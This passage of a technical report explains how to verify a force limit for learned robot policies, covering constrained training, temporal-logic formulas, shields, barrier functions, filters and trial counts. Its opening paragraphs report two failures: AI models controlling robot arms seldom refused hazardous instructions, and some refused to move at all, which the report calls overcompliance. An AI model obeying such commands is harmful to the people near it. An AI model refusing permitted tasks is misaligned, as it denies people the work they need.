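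AI models controlling physical robots have failed both to refuse hazardous instructions and to complete tasks safely near people. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes RoboHarm, a test in which three AI systems controlling real robot arms received hazardous instructions in 300 trials. They explicitly refused for safety reasons in 22 trials, and 20 of those were one model refusing one task. *LEASH* (2026) reports that four leading models never safely completed either of two tasks with a person present: moving a cleaver around a hand and handing someone a small knife. In many trials, the robot did not begin the necessary movement.

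A good test should therefore distinguish obeying a limit from abandoning the task. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) does this for a humanoid that must stay below 30% of its top speed when a person is within a metre. The correct response is to move slowly enough, while refusing to move is overcompliance and slowing down too little is undercompliance. In the cup task, closing the drawer with 18 newtons would be correct, leaving it open would be overcompliance, and reducing the force only from 30 newtons to 25 would be undercompliance.

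### Fewer violations, but no guarantee

For the 20-newton limit, language is needed only once, to turn the sentence into a cost that can be computed from force-sensor readings. The designer still has to choose what the cost measures. Suppose the robot pushes with 30 newtons in one attempt out of 100 and stays within the limit in the rest. If the cost is 1 for any attempt that violates the limit, the average is 0.01. If the cost is the largest excess over the limit during an attempt, in newtons, the average is 0.1, the same as for a robot that exceeds the limit by 0.1 newtons every time, even though that robot is much less likely to break anything.

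One way to give rare, severe violations more weight is to limit the *conditional value at risk*, the average cost over the worst attempts, such as the worst 5%. Chua and colleagues include this in their framework. At 5%, it would be 2 newtons for the robot with the occasional hard push and 0.1 newtons for the other. This measures danger better, but it is still an average, so limiting it doesn't rule out a harmful push on the next attempt. *Physical AI* notes that constraints on expected cost cannot certify individual actions.

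The policy also breaks the limit while learning it. In the route example, $\lambda$ took 14 batches to become large enough to change the policy. With 100 attempts per batch and a violation in a fifth of them, the policy broke the limit 280 times before it changed. Even a policy that exactly met a 1% budget from the start would break the limit about 50 times in 5,000 attempts. On a physical robot, each violation is a real push on a drawer. To prevent these violations, the designer has to restrict exploration from the first attempt, for example with a safety filter that replaces dangerous actions before the robot carries them out.

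## What further verification does a safety-critical robot need?

Constrained training can't rule out a hard push, so the rule "never push harder than 20 newtons" needs separate checks if such a push could injure someone. Engineers have to turn the rule into a formula that software can test, enforce it while the robot moves, allow for what the sensors miss, and measure how often the complete system still fails.

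### Turning the limit into a formula

In signal temporal logic (STL), which works with measured quantities, the limit is

$$\varphi=\Box_{[0,T]}\,(F\le 20),$$

where $F$ is the force in newtons, $T$ is the length of the attempt and $\Box$ means "at all times".

STL also measures how comfortably an attempt satisfies a formula, which is called its *robustness*. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define the robustness of a single comparison as its distance from the threshold. When "and" joins two requirements, the robustness is the smaller of the two values. "At all times" works like a long chain of "and", so the robustness of the force limit is the smallest margin over time:

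$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\,\big(20-F(t)\big).$$

Suppose the force sensor reads 12, 17 and then 19 newtons. The margins below the 20-newton limit are 8, 3 and 1, so the robustness is 1 and the attempt passes. But if each reading can be wrong by up to 2 newtons, the hardest push was between 17 and 21 newtons and the true robustness is between −1 and 3, so the result is inconclusive. To be sure of a pass, the team has to require a measured robustness of at least 2, which means no reading above 18 newtons.

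A sensor can also miss a push between readings. At 100 readings a second, a five-millisecond knock may go unrecorded, so the team needs either faster readings or a larger margin.

Software can calculate a range for the robustness before the attempt ends. After the readings of 12 and 17, the final robustness can't be higher than 3, because later readings can only lower the minimum. A monitor can therefore report a violation as soon as it measures one, but it can't confirm that the robot stayed within the limit until the attempt ends. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use such ranges to trigger transitions in reward machines, but their framework assumes that the agent observes the full state.

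### How often translation goes wrong

A single wrong operator can make the formula useless. If a language model writes $\Diamond$ ("at some time") instead of $\Box$, the robot only has to keep the force at or below 20 newtons at one moment. An attempt with forces of 12, 17 and 40 newtons then has a robustness of 8 instead of the correct −20. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) describe a small model that made this mistake. Given the requirement that a projector blind stay closed for the next five minutes, it wrote a formula requiring the blind to be closed only at some point in those five minutes.

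Translation has improved a lot since 2023, but accuracy still depends heavily on the test sentences. In *nl2spec*, Cosler, Hahn and colleagues (2023) used 36 sentences that five experts wrote and expected to be difficult. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) used an older set of computer-generated sentences and a harder set of their own, which often required calculations such as converting feet to metres. Ye and Yin used 500 requirements written by specialists in areas such as driving and drones. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used three sets of sentences, including commands for a mine rover.

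The table gives results for a general-purpose model in each study. LTL stands for linear temporal logic.

| Work | Logic | Model | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosler and colleagues | LTL | Codex | 44.4% |
| Ye and colleagues, older set | STL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% |
| Ye and colleagues, harder set in English, judged by people | STL | Claude Opus 4.7 | 53% |
| Ye and Yin | STL | Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% |
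| Schön and colleagues, rover commands | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.2% |
| Schön and colleagues, deeply nested formulas | LTL | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% |

A well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. In tests of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 93.7% of the system's formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% matched the intended meaning.

The 20-newton sentence has one threshold and one operator, so it is simpler than most of these test cases, and a current model will probably get its structure right. A more likely mistake is to connect $F$ to the wrong measurement. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks, on which systems scored almost perfectly, for ignoring this step. For example, a force sensor at the wrist measures how hard the arm pushes on the drawer but not how tightly the fingers squeeze the cup. If the speaker meant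 to limit both forces, a correct formula that uses only the wrist sensor would cover just one of them.

### Helping people check the formula

People are bad at judging formal specifications by reading them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag and asked whether each would guarantee a win. Participants chose between "valid" and two kinds of "invalid", and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications that allowed a loss, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right. Experience with formal methods helped somewhat, but writing the formula out in English or drawing it as a tree made no significant difference.

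This task was harder than checking a translation, because participants had to work out every behaviour that the specification allowed. But someone who approves a safety limit has to do much the same.

Breaking the formula into parts can make it easier to check. The nl2spec tool pairs each phrase of the sentence with its part of the formula, and the user corrects the parts that look wrong. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) considers short explanations and timeline drawings to make checking easier.

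Ye and Yin instead translate the formula back into ordinary language. The user accepts the result or explains what is wrong so the model can try again. This raised the accuracy of the four strongest models from 81–89% to 98.0–99.2%. Accuracy improved much less when the model was told only that its formula was wrong.

A language model played the user in those tests, so they don't show how well people would do. In a separate audit, experts confirmed 629 of 634 accepted formulas. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with human users, who accepted a formula in 202. Acceptance doesn't prove the formula was right, because a user could easily read "the force never exceeds 20 newtons" and accept it without noticing that it leaves out the grip.

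Examples can bring out such omissions. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) takes two rival formulas, finds an example run on which they disagree, and asks the user whether that run is acceptable. For the drawer, the run could contain a tap of 25 newtons that lasts a hundredth of a second. The formula above forbids the tap, but a rival that ignores very short peaks allows it:

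$$\Box\big(F>20\rightarrow\Diamond_{[0,\,0.05]}\,F\le 20\big).$$

A person who can't read either formula can still decide whether the tap matters.

A translator can also decline to answer. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, score each formula by how well its back-translation matches the original sentence and how often repeated translations agree. They then choose the most permissive cut-off that satisfies

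$$\frac{k+1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $n$ is the number of test sentences with known answers, $k$ is the number of wrong formulas that the cut-off would accept, and $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk. With 99 test sentences and a risk of 5%, the cut-off can let through at most four wrong formulas.

The 5% refers to all sentences, including those the system declines to translate. If it accepts only half of them, up to 10% of the accepted formulas could be wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average, and only if new sentences resemble the test sentences. Such a guarantee is useful for a robot that receives many new commands. For one permanent limit, it makes more sense for a specialist to read the formula and try it on example runs.

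### Enforcing the limit while the robot moves

A correct formula can detect a hard push, but a safety filter is needed to prevent one. One kind of filter, a *shield*, uses a model of the environment to determine which actions are safe in each state and restricts the policy to them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning.

A shield must block actions that make a later violation unavoidable, as well as those that cause one immediately. For example, if a heavy drawer is already sliding so fast that it will hit its stop with more than 20 newtons whatever the arm does next, the shield needed to block the earlier push that gave the drawer its speed. To do this, the shield calculates a *winning region*, the set of states from which the robot can still avoid a violation forever, and allows an action only if every possible outcome stays inside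 that region.

The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for statistical errors in a model learned from data by building the shield for a range of models that fit the data. The resulting guarantee is strong but not absolute, and has the form "with 95% confidence, the robot keeps to the limit with a probability of at least 99.9%".

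Shields suit problems with a limited number of distinct states. A *control barrier function*, the subject of the overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019), is a natural choice for a continuous quantity such as force. The designer chooses a function $h$ that is zero or positive when the robot is safe, which here is $h=20-F$. At every step $k$, the filter requires

$$h(x_{k+1})-h(x_k)\ge-\alpha\,h(x_k),\qquad 0<\alpha\le 1,$$

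where $x_k$ is the state and $\alpha$ determines how quickly the robot may use up its margin. With $\alpha=0.5$, the margin can shrink by at most half in each step. A robot pushing with 12 newtons has a margin of 8, so its next push can be at most 16 newtons, followed by at most 18 and then 19. It can approach the limit but never cross it. If the policy proposes an action that would break the inequality, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies it.

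This works if the filter has the right current state, predicts the next force correctly and always has an acceptable action available. Force is hard to predict because it can jump when two objects touch. Lee, Kim and Sloth (2026), in *Safety-Critical Control for Smoothed Implicit Contact Dynamics*, made the problem easier by smoothing the jump in their contact model and approximating the smoothed model with a straight line at each step.

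Their standard filter still broke the force limit in simulation when it predicted too little force. Less smoothing made the predictions more accurate but didn't always make the robot safer. In a test with a small box and a limit of 0.25 newtons, only one of four smoothing settings, an intermediate one, kept the force within the limit. The researchers then added a fixed safety margin to the inequality, which eliminated the violations in four simulated systems. They did not test the method on a physical robot.

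Suppose the filter can underestimate the next force on the drawer by up to 2 newtons. When the robot is pushing with 19 newtons, the inequality with $\alpha=0.5$ allows a next push of 19.5, so the filter must keep its predicted force at or below 17.5. This makes the robot gentler than the limit requires, and it may fail to close a drawer that needs 19 newtons.

Another option is to limit the arm's energy instead of predicting its force. *ContactRL* (2025) uses this approach to enforce a 50-newton limit on contact with people, because filters based on force need precise contact models. The link between energy and force still depends on what the robot hits, however. If a mass $m$ moving at speed $v$ hits a surface that behaves like a spring of stiffness $K$, the peak force is

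$$F_{\max}=v\sqrt{Km}.$$

A 2-kilogram mass moving at 0.2 metres per second hits a surface with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre with a peak force of 20 newtons. If the surface is four times as stiff, the same speed and energy produce 40 newtons. A designer who relies on an energy limit should therefore calculate it for the stiffest surface the robot might hit.

The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) lists three requirements for force safety: reliable force sensing, controllers that regulate force, and hard limits at run time. A filter provides the hard limits but can't make up for a faulty sensor.

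### Shields when the state is hidden

A standard shield requires the robot's current state to be known. When the sensors can't determine it, a shield can instead track every state that remains possible. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, call this set the *belief support*, meaning the states to which a belief gives a probability above zero. The shield allows an action only if the robot can stay safe whichever of those states it is in.

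Suppose a camera can't show whether a drawer is free or jammed. The belief support is then {free, jammed}. The shield blocks a fast push, which would exceed 20 newtons if the drawer were jammed, but allows a gentle one. If the drawer moves, the shield removes "jammed" from the set and can allow a faster push.

This method needs only a list of possible changes, not their probabilities. For a rule that only forbids something, such as the force limit, the list may include changes that never happen, but it must include every change that can. If the designer didn't think of a jam, the guarantee doesn't cover one. The shield also treats a one-in-a-million chance of a jam the same as an even chance, so it can be very cautious.

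Carr and colleagues tested such shields in six grid worlds with hidden information. The table shows the average number of safety violations across the six for one learning algorithm trained on 5,000 episodes.

| Training method | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
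| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shielded agents often learned faster too, because they didn't waste attempts on dangerous actions. Agents that received the belief support as extra information but had no shield still made unsafe choices.

The last two rows show the risk of using a filter only during training. *HULK* (2026) trains humanoid robots for forceful tasks with a filter based on a control barrier function, then removes it before deployment. The paper acknowledges that the resulting policy does not inherit the filter's theoretical guarantee. A robot with a strict force limit should therefore keep its filter during deployment.

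The shields in these experiments took only a few minutes to compute, but grid worlds have few enough states for software to list. A kitchen has too many states to list, and nobody can write down every way a drawer might stick.

### Learned filters and hazards that cameras miss

Researchers have tried learning states from images instead of listing them. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a world model that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called a *latent state*, and predicts how actions change it. A learned filter then overrides the policy when the predictions lead towards a failure, such as spilling the contents of a bag. The method was designed for failures visible to a camera. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) contrasts such filters with traditional ones, which assume a fully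 observed system.

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when the camera can't show the hazard. A robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax got hotter than 72°C. With only an ordinary colour camera, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it lifted the pan every time.

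Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this problem. A simple classifier using the colour images correctly labelled 87% of moments as safe or overheated, but mostly because safe moments were common. Its balanced accuracy was only 63%, compared with 98% for infrared images.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour camera could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. In more than half of 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-based model put the probability of a spill below 20% just before the robot spilled the rice. A model that also used a touch sensor made this mistake once.

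Kim and colleagues call the wax problem an *estimation gap*, because the robot can't tell whether it is safe now, and the rice problem a *prediction gap*, because it can't tell whether it is about to become unsafe. A robot relying on a camera has both gaps for the 20-newton limit. A good force sensor closes the estimation gap, but even a perfect measurement of the current push may not show that the drawer will jam two centimetres further on.

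The researchers found a partial remedy for each gap. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict infrared images but gave it only colour images during the test. Its filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, though often earlier than necessary. The colour images still contained little information about temperature, so the model had probably learned that lifting the pan is safer, but not exactly when to lift it.

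For the rice, they used 50 recorded spills to choose a stricter threshold, aiming to let through at most about 12% of spills. Both filters then let through 14%. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the camera-based filter allowed only 18% of attempts, while the filter with touch allowed 60%. Lacking touch no longer made the robot less safe, but it kept the robot from doing its job. The 12% target depends on future spills resembling the recorded ones.

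An overall guarantee can hide a particular danger, just as Robometer's overall accuracy hid its trouble telling the drawers apart. If 3% of all recorded hazards involve a jammed drawer, a filter can miss all of them and still detect 97% of hazards overall. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), a robot had to move a ball through a maze in which a block appeared only in the camera image. A filter whose latent state no longer represented the block still met its overall limit on missed hazards, but it missed a much larger share of the hazards that the block caused.

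### How many trials are enough?

Since every guarantee so far depends on assumptions, the team also has to test the finished robot. If the robot breaks the limit with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no violations in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a given $p$ at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

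If $n$ trials produce no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is near $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a violation. At the 75 resets an hour that Schroeder and colleagues' system needed, those trials would take 4,000 hours, or more than five months without a break. A single violation would raise the requirement to about 474,000 trials.

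Small hardware tests provide far less verification than a safety-critical robot needs. Kim and colleagues' filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but the 95% interval for its true success rate extended down to 80%.

Repeating a test doesn't always add independent evidence. Suppose a team tests 100 drawers 3,000 times each and sees no violations. If violations depend mainly on whether a drawer sticks, the team has tested only about 100 independent cases, and up to about 3% of drawers could still cause violations. The trials also have to resemble actual use. A simulator can run 300,000 attempts quickly, but the resulting bound on the violation rate applies only to the simulated drawer.

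Retraining restarts the count because it produces a different policy. Even a small update can change how the robot behaves in a rare situation, and success in the old trials doesn't show that the new policy would have succeeded in them. Likewise, when a team finds a violation and fixes the cause, only the trials after the fix count towards the new bound.

Testing one version after another until one passes is also misleading. A policy with a 1% violation rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a violation. If a team tests 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The team should therefore choose the final version before testing it with new trials.

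A fixed safety filter can reduce how much verification must be repeated after retraining. If engineers have shown that it keeps the force below 20 newtons for any action a policy might propose, that result still applies to the new policy. But if they tested the filter only with the old policy's actions, the new policy may propose actions they never tested. The team should also record the robustness of every trial, not just whether it passed. A thousand trials with peaks near 12 newtons are more reassuring than a thousand with peaks near 19.8, even though neither set contains a violation.

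### Standards and law

Safety standards cover some of this verification. ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation. It sets requirements for safety functions, such as limiting force and speed, regardless of what software chooses the movements, so it applies to a factory robot with a learned policy. It doesn't prescribe how to verify the learning, and it doesn't cover a robot in a home kitchen.

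The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, addresses learned behaviour more directly. An independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation also requires control systems to keep such machines within their defined task and movement space. It doesn't make clear whether a policy that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving. If a conventional filter enforces the 20-newton limit and the learned policy has no safety function, the requirement for an independent assessment of learned safety components may not apply, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep the filter and the policy separate.

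The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set measures and probability thresholds in advance and test the systems against them. A substantial change to the system requires a new assessment, unless the provider planned the change and included it in the original assessment. This is similar to restarting the trial count after retraining. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither the Act nor the Machinery Regulation sets a number of trials for a learned policy, so a manufacturer must decide whether one violation in 100,000 attempts is rare enough and defend that choice.
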